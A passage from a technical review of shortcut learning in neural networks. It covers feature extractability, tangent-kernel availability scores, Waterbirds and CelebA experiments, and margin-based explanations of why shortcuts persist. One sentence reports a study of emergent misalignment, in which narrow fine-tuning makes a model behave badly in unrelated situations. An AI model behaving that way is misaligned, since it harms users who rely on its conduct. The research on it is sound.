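which is above 1 when the core feature is easier to extract. The other quantity that Lovering and colleagues varied was the evidence against the shortcut, meaning the share of training examples that have the shortcut feature without the core feature.

They first trained a small network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the network made no errors on conflicting sequences once 0.1% of the training data, or 200 sequences, were counterexamples to the shortcut. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

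The other two core features had ratios of about 0.002 or less, so this experiment compares one easy feature with three very hard ones and can't show how behaviour changes in between. Oddly, sending the hardest feature's labels took 398,000 bits, though sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a classifier takes only 200,000. Lovering and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted. They were confidently wrong about later labels, and a label given a probability of 1% takes 6.6 bits to send.

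Lovering and colleagues covered a wider range in their experiments with pretrained models. They wrote 20 small datasets in which a model had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Each dataset started with 2,000 sentences for which the two features predicted the same label. They then introduced counterexamples at rates from 0.1% to 50% and recorded, for each dataset, the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model performed almost perfectly.

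The more extractable the core feature was compared with the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. When the core feature was clearly easier to extract, the models followed it without any counterexamples. BERT and T5 could learn every core feature when tested on it alone, so their errors on the harder datasets came from the competition between features.

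In a later summary, Lovering and colleagues report that relative extractability correlates with average test performance at 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, but only 0.14 for a network without this kind of pretraining, which struggled with many of the tasks. The correlations rest on 20 datasets built around three grammatical rules, so they are less precise than correlations from 20 independent datasets would be. The researchers caution that they didn't change extractability directly and so haven't shown that it causes the preference.

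### Rewards and prompts

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with rewards instead of labels. GPT-2 continued a film review, and a second model scored the sentiment of its continuation. GPT-2 got a high reward for positive text if the prompt had the core feature and for negative text if it didn't. In one task, the core feature was a rating above six out of ten, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating.

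When training included no counterexamples, GPT-2 scored higher on prompts with only one of the two features if the core feature was relatively easy to extract. With the easiest core features, it performed well on prompts that had only the shortcut, even without counterexamples in training. Three harder core features required counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and 50%.

GPT-2 sometimes stopped relying on the shortcut without learning the core feature. On prompts with the core feature alone, which never appeared in training, more counterexamples clearly helped in only one task. In the hardest task, which involved counting spaces, a high rate of counterexamples made GPT-2 do badly even on prompts with both features. At a counterexample rate of 50%, only a quarter of the training prompts had the core feature, so a model that always wrote negative text would have been right three quarters of the time.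 Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learned to do this. They discarded runs that did poorly on prompts with neither feature, so their results describe only training that went reasonably well.

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, the examples labelled 1 might all be positive film reviews and those labelled 0 negative restaurant reviews. They then tested which rule the model followed on 1,200 examples for which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

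Both tested versions of GPT-3 generally followed the sentiment on reviews. They differed on sentence pairs, where the standard task is to judge whether one sentence implies the other. The table shows how often each version followed the alternative feature instead of the standard task.

| Alternative feature | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
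| Government text or telephone call | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Length | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |

Si and colleagues say the original model prefers shallow features on sentence pairs. But its strongest preference was for genre, which depends on meaning as much as wording. Its result for length was close to 50%, which could mean that it had no preference or that it couldn't detect either feature reliably.

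Counterexamples had surprisingly little effect. The researchers replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones whose labels fitted the alternative feature but not the standard task, so that the alternative fitted all 16 labels. Averaged over all the datasets, the instruction-tuned model still followed the alternative only 51.6% of the time, up from 30.5%. Adding an explanation to each example, such as a note that the review ends with an exclamation mark, raised the figure to 64.3%. Si and colleagues suggest that prompting may work partly by cueing a task the model has already learned. If so, the availability of a feature in a prompt depends on whether it belongs to such a task, as well as on how easily the model can detect it.

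### Newer models

GPT-2, BERT and GPT-3 are far behind current models. Several 2026 studies use newer ones, but they give less direct evidence about availability because most of them don't set two features against each other.

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen3.8-27B. For 70 kinds of fact, such as the continent of each place, they took facts that a model already knew and replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so that the answer for every place in Europe became "crab" and for every place in Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on some facts of each kind and checked whether it gave the right word for the others.

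Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's activations. This score predicted how well the new words generalised, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The model's ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor. After they controlled for that ability, the size of the dataset and how common the subjects are in text, the correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82. So a model can state a fact but make little use of it when learning something new, much as BERT could represent who followed whom and still rely on word overlap.

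Yang and Park (2026) provide causal evidence in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the relative positions of cities, varying only the random starting parameters and the order of the data. The models did almost equally well in pretraining. Yang and Park then trained all of them to judge angles between cities, using examples that never combined the Americas with the rest of the world. On examples that combined the two, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

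In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park wrote each city's true coordinates into the model's activations during pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%. It stayed at 17% when they used shuffled coordinates, which marked each city consistently but in the wrong place. Lovering and colleagues did not include this kind of intervention, which makes a feature easier to use and then observes the result. Because the experiment had no rival shortcut, it shows that an easily used feature helps a model generalise, but not that the model would choose that feature over a competing one.

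Measurements before fine-tuning were less useful for choosing between individual models. Ranking the pretrained models with a linear classifier put 7 of the 15 best in the top tenth. This is far more than expected by chance, but most of the models in that tenth were not among the best.

A similar approach may work for broader changes in behaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on test questions, measured before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

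The language model Tülu 3 often writes "I hope it is correct" when answering two-part mathematics problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this habit to training examples that happened to contain the phrase. When the researchers removed the phrase from the training data, the model never used it, and adding similar examples without the phrase changed how often it appeared. This is evidence about predictability more than availability, because the researchers changed how often the phrase accompanied such problems, not how easy either was to detect.

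*Belief-Sim* (2026) removed shortcut features from test examples and counted how often the answers of fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models changed. Almost no answers changed when only the final layer had been trained. Changes were more common after full fine-tuning, and on one dataset a fully fine-tuned Qwen model changed 11% of its answers. The shortcuts in these datasets may have been hard to extract or not very predictive, so the low rates don't show that newer models resist shortcuts in general.

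### Measuring availability before the outcome is known

Availability can explain why a network used a feature only if it is measured independently of which feature the network used. Hermann and colleagues, for example, found that networks were more sensitive to the background in Waterbirds than the optimal classifier was, and concluded that the background was more available than the bird. If that sensitivity is the only evidence, saying that the network used the background because it was more available just repeats the result.

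Li and colleagues' definition of a shortcut has the same limit, because it depends on how the trained model performs on conflicting examples.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, nesting, pixel area | They set it when making the data | Before training |
| Linear readability | They fit a linear classifier to the network's activations | Before training or fine-tuning |
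| Description length | They train classifiers to detect each feature by itself | Apart from training on the ambiguous data |
| Size of the smallest network that can learn a feature | They train networks of many sizes on that feature | Apart from training on the ambiguous data |
| Conflict accuracy, share of answers that change without the shortcut | They test the trained network | After training |

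The measures in the last row show which feature a network uses. The others can predict it, but each has a weakness. Amplification gives a reason why a network learns one feature faster, but nobody knows how strongly photographs "amplify" water compared with a bird. Description length can be computed for almost any feature that researchers can label, but it only measures how quickly a model learns each feature alone and doesn't explain why one is easier.

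These measures of availability depend on the network as well as the feature. On Dogs vs Cats, for example, the label that Lim and colleagues' network learned depended on whether it started from ImageNet weights.

Researchers could test this on Waterbirds with several networks, with and without pretraining. For each network, they could measure the description length of the bird label and the background label on pictures with evenly mixed backgrounds, then train it on the standard dataset. If availability explains which label a network learns, the networks for which the bird label is easier relative to the background label should classify more waterbirds on land correctly.

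Even a successful test wouldn't fully explain the result. Separate scores for the bird and the background could predict which one a network will rely on more, but the rule that best fits the Waterbirds network combines the two. Lim and colleagues use the network's neural tangent kernel to compute an availability score for any candidate label, including a combination. Unlike amplification or description length, this measure isn't independent of predictability. A shortcut label's availability score rose when they made the label agree more often with the ground truth.

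## Predicting the learned label from the tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. Suppose a network takes a training step on a picture of a duck on a lake, labelled "waterbird". If the step moves the network's output further towards "waterbird" for a sparrow on a lake than for a duck in a forest, it has taught the network more about the background than about the bird.

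### One training step

Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for a picture $x$, with a positive number meaning "waterbird". The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how much the output changes for a small change in each of the network's parameters $\theta$. A training step on another picture $x'$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\ell'(x')\,\nabla f(x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell'(x')$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for $x'$. The output for $x$ therefore changes by about

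$$\Delta f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\ell'(x')\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

The function $K$ is the tangent kernel. For a linear classifier $f(x)=v\cdot x$, the gradient with respect to $v$ is $x$, so $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'$. Two pictures then have a large kernel value if they match over many bright pixels, as they easily can when they share a background.

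For a training set of $n$ pictures, the kernel is an $n\times n$ matrix. With squared error and small steps on the whole set, the vector of remaining errors $r = y - f$ shrinks according to $\dot r = -\eta K r$. An eigenvector $v_i$ of $K$ is a pattern of errors that training shrinks without changing its shape, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ sets the speed:

$$v_i\cdot r(t) = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\; v_i\cdot r(0).$$

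Networks therefore first remove errors along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which is called spectral bias. The formula is exact only if the kernel stays constant during training, as it does in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) derive the corresponding rule for a single training step in an ordinary network, using the kernel at that step.

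The set of 1,000 bird photographs shows how this can lead a network to learn one label before another. Write $b$ for the background label and $y$ for the ground truth, each coded as +1 or −1. Then $y = 0.9\,b + c$, where the correction $c$ is small for the 950 aligned photographs and large for the 50 conflicting ones. Suppose $b$ and $c$ are both eigenvectors, with $\eta\lambda = 1$ for $b$ and 0.1 for $c$, and the network's output starts at zero. The table gives the output in the direction of the correct class, so a negative number is a wrong answer.

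| Time | Share of $b$ learned | Share of $c$ learned | Output, aligned | Output, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 95% | 26% | 0.88 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 100% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Until about time 6.4, the network classifies every photograph by its background. After that, it classifies all 1,000 correctly. The eigenvalues determine which label the network fits first, but it still eventually fits the ground truth on its training set.

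Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for a simplified data model. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples is aligned and the shortcut and core features have strengths $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$, the network learns the shortcut faster at first when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c.$$

The shortcut has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at 95% agreement, but twice as strong at 75%. The theorem guarantees an initial period in which the network's expected answers on conflicting examples are wrong, but it doesn't cover later training. Fazla and Hashemi observed the same order in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. For landbirds on land, the network's output for the background alone levelled off much sooner than its output for the bird alone.

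### Four clusters of birds

The example assumed its eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues derive them for a linear network whose inputs form round Gaussian clusters. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has centre $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. Their Proposition 3.1 states that each eigenfunction, the counterpart of an eigenvector for a continuous distribution, is proportional to $x\cdot v$, where $v$ is an eigenvector of

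$$M = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mu_k\mu_k^\top.$$

If $a$ is the eigenvalue of $M$ for $v$, the kernel's eigenvalue is

$$\lambda = \sum_k \pi_k\sigma_k^2 + a.$$

The proof applies the linear kernel to $x\cdot v$ and averages over the data, which gives $x\cdot \mathbb{E}[ss^\top]v$, where $\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$ is $M$ plus the average variance times the identity matrix. The variance adds the same amount in every direction, so only the centres and sizes of the clusters can make the network learn one direction faster than another. Directions close to the centre of a large cluster tend to have large eigenvalues.

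To apply this to birds, we describe each picture by two numbers. The first is $+s$ for a water background and $-s$ for a land background, and the second is $+c$ for a waterbird and $-c$ for a landbird. Each of the four combinations is the centre of one cluster. The two kinds of bird are equally common.

| $s$ | $c$ | Agreement | Eigenvalues of $M$ | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 and 1 | None |
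| 1 | 1 | 95% | 1.9 and 0.1 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 4 and 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 4.84 and 0.16 | (0.91, 0.42) |

Raising the agreement from 50% to 95% creates one fast direction, which runs through the two aligned clusters. When $s = c$, this direction weights bird and background equally, so a waterbird on land gets a value of zero. Imbalance alone therefore slows the network in separating the two features without biasing it toward the background. In the last row, the background also has the larger signal. The leading eigenfunction there gives a waterbird on land a value of −1.39, and its sign matches the background in all four clusters.

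The function $x\cdot v$ gives opposite values to opposite inputs. In this layout, a waterbird on land and a landbird on water are opposite points, so no such function can classify both as landbirds. The proposition can explain why a network learns the background early, but producing the "both" rule in this example requires a constant term or some nonlinearity.

The link between eigenvalues and the main directions of the data may extend beyond linear networks. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) finds that in very deep networks, under conditions that keep training close to linear, the kernel's eigenvectors align with the main directions of a normalised version of the dataset.

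### Linear and ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues used the tangent kernel to explain why their linear networks had little shortcut bias and their ReLU networks had more. They analysed wide two-layer networks and data with one cluster per class, one centred at $(a_1\mu_1, a_2\mu_2)$ and the other at the opposite point. Feature $i$ has class average $\mu_i$, which determines how well the feature predicts the label, and amplification $a_i$.

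Two approximations make the problem solvable. The first treats each cluster as so narrow that it is almost a point. The second concerns the ReLU kernel, which depends on the angle between two inputs through

$$h(u) = \tfrac{1}{\pi}\Big(u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\Big),$$

where $u$ is the cosine of that angle. They replace $h(u)$ by the quadratic $\tfrac{815}{3072}(1+u)^2$.

Bias is measured by multiplying the amplification of feature $i$ by a factor $b_i$ and computing how well the new prediction function aligns with the old one. The sensitivity $\zeta_i$ is a derivative of this alignment with respect to $b_i$ at $b_i = 1$. If the first derivative gives the two features equal sensitivities, the second is used, and so on.

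Theorem 3 states that in a linear network $|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2|$ is zero for every derivative, whatever the amplifications. In a ReLU network, according to Theorem 4, the first difference appears at the ninth derivative. With $p_i$ standing for the product $a_i\mu_i$, it is

$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2| = 5670\,\frac{p_1^8\,p_2^8\,(p_1^2-p_2^2)}{(p_1^2+p_2^2)^9}.$$

The sign depends only on which feature has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. If two features predict the label equally well, the network is biased towards the more amplified one. With the earlier class averages of 1.28 for the core feature and 1.04 for the shortcut, the network is biased towards the shortcut once the shortcut is amplified more than 1.24 times as much as the core feature.

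Theorem 3 is narrower than it sounds because it assumes almost no spread within the classes. Under that assumption, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, so a small change in amplification multiplies the whole prediction function by a constant, which does not change the alignment measure. The function is proportional to $a_1^2\mu_1 z_1 + a_2^2\mu_2 z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the features before amplification. When two typical feature values conflict, the prediction therefore still follows the feature with the larger $a_i\mu_i$. A linear network trained to the end on realistic data does become insensitive to amplification, but because of the within-class spread that the theorem excludes.

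Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting the quadratic kernel and the exact ReLU kernel to 50 examples, and both followed the predicted trend. But the standard deviation within each class was only 0.01, compared with 1 in their main synthetic experiments. Lim and colleagues consider it risky to assume narrow clusters, because real images are widely scattered around their cluster centres.

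### A score for any candidate label

Nobody has a formula for the eigenfunctions of a ResNet, but researchers can compute its kernel on a sample of images. For a candidate label $g$, written as a list of +1s and −1s, Lim and colleagues define availability as

$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}}\left(v_i\cdot\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)^2,$$

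where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. The score is high if $g$ lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

Take one picture from each group, with $s = 2$ and $c = 1$ as in the cluster example. In the order waterbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on water and landbird on land, the linear kernel is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 & 3 & -5\\ -3 & 5 & -5 & 3\\ 3 & -5 & 5 & -3\\ -5 & 3 & -3 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|K\|_F = \sqrt{272} \approx 16.5.$$

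| Candidate label | $g$ | $g^\top K g$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 64 | 0.97 |
| "Both" | (1, −1, −1, −1) | 20 | 0.30 |
| Bird | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 16 | 0.24 |
| Always "landbird" | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The "both" rule scores slightly above the bird rule because it partly overlaps with the background. A label's score doesn't depend directly on whether the label is correct, because the formula doesn't include the ground truth, though the ground truth can affect the score through the images in the sample and the changes training has already made to the kernel.

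### The measured gaps

Lim and colleagues computed the scores on 500 random training images and subtracted the ground truth's score from the score of their "shortcut label", which for the digits is the shortcut-only label. The table gives the gap at the 1,000th training update, averaged over five runs. SD adds a penalty on large outputs to the cross-entropy loss.

| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored-MNIST | Patched-MNIST |
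|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0153 ± 0.045 | 0.0203 ± 0.0162 | 0.0977 ± 0.0129 | 0.0160 ± 0.0061 |
| Squared error | 0.0182 ± 0.0079 | 0.0258 ± 0.0086 | 0.0832 ± 0.0040 | 0.0121 ± 0.0048 |
| SD | 0.0182 ± 0.0064 | 0.0164 ± 0.0057 | 0.0728 ± 0.0220 | 0.0140 ± 0.0040 |

All twelve averages are positive, and the gap is clearest for Colored-MNIST. For Waterbirds under cross-entropy, the spread is listed as 0.045, almost three times the average gap. If that spread is right, the five gaps can't all be positive, yet Lim and colleagues describe the learned label's score as consistently higher. Every other spread in their table has four decimal places, so 0.045 may be a misprint for 0.0045.

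The Waterbirds and CelebA gaps also depend on very few images. The "both" rule differs from the ground truth only on waterbirds on land, and a random sample of 500 training images contains about six of them. The two labels differ on about four blond men in CelebA and about 25 images in the digit datasets. Sampling extra images from the smallest groups would make the gap estimates more precise, provided the researchers then weighted the groups back to their original shares.

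### Patch size, saliency maps and pretraining

Three further experiments test whether the score reflects a real property of the shortcut. In the first, Lim and colleagues increased the size of the patch in Patched-MNIST from 1×1 pixel to 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7. The patch label's score rose with patch size, as expected from the linear kernel. A patch of $p$ pixels at full brightness adds $p$ to the inner product of two patched images, so the smallest patch adds 1 and the largest adds 49. A bigger patch is no better at predicting the digit class, so the result supports reading the score as a measure of availability.

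The second experiment split the output of a two-layer convolutional network into one part for each eigenvector and used saliency maps to show which pixels most affected the loss for each part. The parts with the largest eigenvalues depended on the patch in Patched-MNIST, the background in Waterbirds, and the edges of the face or the background in CelebA. The maps show which image regions affect these parts, but not which label the parts favour. The maps also come from a much smaller network than the ResNet-18 whose predictions gave the "both" rule.

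The third experiment is the most convincing because it changes the network and keeps the data fixed, though it is only one comparison on one dataset. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Dogs vs Cats, the "only dark cats are cats" label scored higher than the ground truth early and late in training. When the ResNet-18 started from ImageNet weights, the ground truth scored higher throughout. The test predictions reversed in the same way. Dogs and cats were equally common, so a preference for the more common class can't explain the reversal.

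### "Always landbird" as a competing label

Lim and colleagues also report a case where the score failed. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. By the end of training, the test predictions were closest to the background label, even though its score had been below the ground truth's throughout. The "both" rule had scored above the ground truth.

Their explanation is that the network first learned to answer "landbird" for every picture. That answer matches the "both" rule and the ground truth more often than it matches the background label, so those two scored higher and seemed to be learned sooner. On the standard test set, always answering "landbird" matches the "both" rule 89% of the time, the ground truth 78% and the background label 50%.

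A simple calculation suggests how much class frequencies can affect the score. Features active in every picture add the same positive amount to every entry of the kernel. If the kernel consisted only of this constant, a label's score would be the square of its average value, which depends only on how often the label is "waterbird". With this constant kernel, the group counts in the standard Waterbirds training set give the following scores.

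| Label | Share labelled "waterbird" | Score from a constant kernel |
|---|---|---|
| "Both" | 22.0% | 0.313 |
| Bird (ground truth) | 23.2% | 0.287 |
| Background | 25.9% | 0.233 |

This is the order found in the experiment with small birds. The calculation also casts doubt on the main results, because class frequencies alone could produce gaps of similar size even if the network made no use of background or gender. A constant kernel gives a gap of 0.026 between the "both" rule and the ground truth, while the measured gaps were 0.015 to 0.018. For CelebA it gives 0.024, and the measured gaps were 0.016 to 0.026.

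A large constant part is likely. Lim and colleagues initialized the final layer's weights to zero, so the initial kernel is the inner product of the features feeding into that layer. In a ResNet-18 these features are never negative, so the kernel's entries are never negative either. Its leading eigenvector therefore moves the output for every picture in the same direction. The digit datasets have classes of nearly equal size, so something else must explain their gaps, and the shortcut is the obvious candidate.

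Centring the kernel removes its constant part. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, give an example with one class at $(-1,0)$, the other at $(1,0)$, and the kernel $x\cdot x'+1$. The classes are equally easy to separate whatever their sizes, but the uncentred alignment between kernel and label rises from 0.71 when the classes are equal in size to 0.91 when one has 90% of the points. The centred alignment is 1 in both cases. In their experiments, centred alignment correlated strongly with accuracy on all five datasets. Uncentred alignment did nearly as well on most, but its correlation with accuracy was −0.45 on one.

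Lim and colleagues cite Baratin and colleagues for their score, but that paper mainly reports the centred version. Baratin and colleagues found similar patterns with uncentred kernels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes are about equally common. Recomputing the Waterbirds and CelebA scores with centred kernels would show how much of each gap remains.

### Order of learning or final label

The label with the higher score was not always the one that the network ended up following.

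| Experiment | Higher score | Closest to the final test predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, pretrained | "Both" | "Both" |
| CelebA, pretrained | "Blond and a woman" | "Blond and a woman" |
| Dogs vs Cats, from scratch | "Only dark cats are cats" | "Only dark cats are cats" |
| Dogs vs Cats, pretrained | Ground truth | Ground truth |
| Colored-MNIST | Colour | Ground truth |
| Patched-MNIST | Patch | Ground truth |
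| Waterbirds with small birds, from scratch | "Both" | Background |

On both digit datasets, the predictions matched the shortcut label better than the true label only early in training. The shortcut still lowered the network's final accuracy on Colored-MNIST to about 92%, compared with more than 98% for training on the original digits. In the experiment with small birds, the scores also correctly predicted which label the network learned first, but not the final one. The score is therefore better supported as a predictor of what a network learns first than of what it learns in the end.

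Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, reached a similar conclusion by training networks on one label at a time. They relabelled CIFAR-10 images according to the sign of a single eigenfunction of the kernel at the start of training. Labels with smaller eigenvalues took longer to fit and led to lower validation accuracy. The eigenvalues predicted which labels would be harder, but the kernel didn't predict how well the networks would do. Linear approximations of the networks did much better than the networks on these labels, but the networks did better on another set of tasks.

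One reason for the difference is that the kernel changes during training. When Baratin and colleagues trained a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10, the kernel's average and largest eigenvalues had grown more than a hundredfold by the time training accuracy reached 100%. The largest eigenvalues grew fastest, and the kernel became more closely aligned with the class labels. In another experiment, they mixed 10,000 ordinary digits with 1,000 difficult examples, and alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary ones. If examples where the shortcut agrees with the label behave like the ordinary digits, and those where it conflicts behave like the difficult ones, an early lead for the shortcut could strengthen itself.

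For Waterbirds, the 1,000th update comes after about 27 passes through the training data, so the kernel has already adapted to the labels. The gap measured at that update is therefore not a forecast made before training.

Lim and colleagues also found the "both" rule by looking at the test predictions and then compared its score with the ground truth's, so their choice of labels depended on the outcome. To predict the learned label, they would have needed to score every candidate in advance, including the "either" rule and the background label, and to decide how to weigh availability against predictability. They give no formula for combining the two, although they separately analyse which features influence a linear network after training.

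A more direct test doesn't need the score at all. If the kernel stays constant and the initial output is zero, the output for any test picture $x$ at time $t$ under squared error is

$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta K(X,X)t}\big)\,y,$$

where $X$ is the training set and $y$ its labels. Researchers could compute this from the Waterbirds kernel before training, sort the predicted answers into the four groups, and read off the predicted rule in the same way as for a trained network. They could then train the network and compare the two tables. If the tables agreed, the initial kernel would have predicted the learned label without anyone having to choose the candidates first.

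## Why the shortcut remains after training

The tangent kernel helps predict which label a network learns first. A network that starts with the background could switch later in training to the bird, which predicts every training label correctly. But it often keeps relying on the background even when it fits every training image, as the standard Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues did.

An earlier explanation is gradient starvation, which Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed in 2021. Each example changes the parameters in proportion to the slope of its loss. With cross-entropy, the size of this slope is $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the example's margin, the network's output in the direction of the correct class. The slope is 0.50 at a margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Once the network classifies the aligned photographs with large margins by using the background, they barely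 change the parameters, so the network learns little more about birds from them.

However, the loss on the conflicting photographs still has a steep slope. The network can reduce this loss by learning to recognise the birds or by memorising those photographs.

### Memorising the conflicting examples

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, designed a task that a classifier could solve perfectly with the core feature alone. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a shortcut $z$ matches it 90% of the time. Each input has 300 coordinates,

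$$x = (10z,\; y,\; \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is 298 random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. The second coordinate equals the label, so the optimal classifier ignores everything else.

The researchers trained a linear classifier with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others, in which the shortcut matched the label 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier had 100% training accuracy and a loss of about $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

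These two accuracies show roughly how the classifier combined its inputs. If the noise coordinates contribute a random amount with standard deviation 1 to the score of a new example, the shortcut must contribute about ±0.90 and the core feature about ±0.38. On a conflicting example, the two sum to 0.38 − 0.90 = −0.52, so the classifier is right only when the noise contributes more than 0.52 toward the correct label. It got every conflicting training example right because it had fitted its noise weights to those examples.

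Puli and colleagues attribute the shortcut's persistence to a bias toward large margins. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins. For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent gradually approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

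A larger version of the task shows why this can favour the shortcut. Suppose there are 10,000 noise coordinates and 1,000 training examples, 10 of which conflict. One option is to put a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on everything else. Another is to put a weight of 0.13 on the shortcut coordinate and set the noise weights to 0.00025 times the sum of the ten conflicting examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

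| | Core feature only | Shortcut and memorised noise |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, aligned training examples | 1 | about 1.3 |
| Margin, conflicting training examples | 1 | about −1.3 + 2.5 = 1.2 |
| Margin, new conflicting examples | 1 | about −1.3 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.023 |

The shortcut needs only a small weight because its coordinate is ten times as large. Memorising the conflicting examples also needs only small weights when there are many noise coordinates. A conflicting example's noise vector overlaps strongly with itself, so the noise weights raise that example's margin by 2.5 but change the scores of other examples by only about 0.08. The margin preference therefore favours a classifier that labels every training example correctly but gets every new conflicting example wrong.

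Puli and colleagues give conditions under which a maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature (Theorem 1). Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ coordinates each, and the shortcut predicts the wrong label for $k$ of them, with $k$ below $n/10$. If $n$ is large enough, $d$ is at least a constant times $k\log(3n)$, and the shortcut's scale exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$, then the classifier relies more on the shortcut with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$. Its accuracy on new examples where the shortcut is wrong is then at most 50%. They also prove, as a corollary, that this can happen even when the classifier has fewer parameters than training examples.

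The theorem as proved doesn't explain the experiment, which falls far outside its conditions. With 100 conflicting examples among 1,000, the proof would require more than 4 billion coordinates, but the experiment had 300. The corollary would require over 100 million training examples even if only one conflicted. The first constant in the proof is about 5.6 million, though much smaller constants may be enough.

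In an experiment of this size, the maximum-margin classifier might not rely heavily on the shortcut. An estimate based on Gordon's inequality, a standard tool for problems with random constraints, gives contributions of about 0.99 from the core feature and 0.09 from the shortcut. Such a classifier would get almost every conflicting test example right. Either training was still far from the maximum margin, which gradient descent can take extremely long to approach, or the optimiser was moving towards a different classifier. The experiment clearly shows memorisation but is weaker evidence that maximising the margin caused it.

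### Equal margins as a test of the cause

If the shortcut remains because margins are unequal, a loss that rewards equal margins should remove it. Puli and colleagues prove this for their linear task. When there are fewer coordinates than examples, any linear classifier that gives every training example the same positive margin must use only the core feature. This is because the shortcut raises the margins of aligned examples and lowers those of conflicting ones, and the noise coordinates almost certainly can't cancel the difference exactly on every example.

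The researchers tried four margin-control losses, which decrease until the margin reaches a target and then increase. One was spectral decoupling (SD), the penalty on large outputs that Lim and colleagues also used. With these losses, the linear classifier reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes. Results were similar for a two-layer network with 200 hidden units, which was still below 50% test accuracy after 40,000 passes of ordinary training but reached 100% with margin control.

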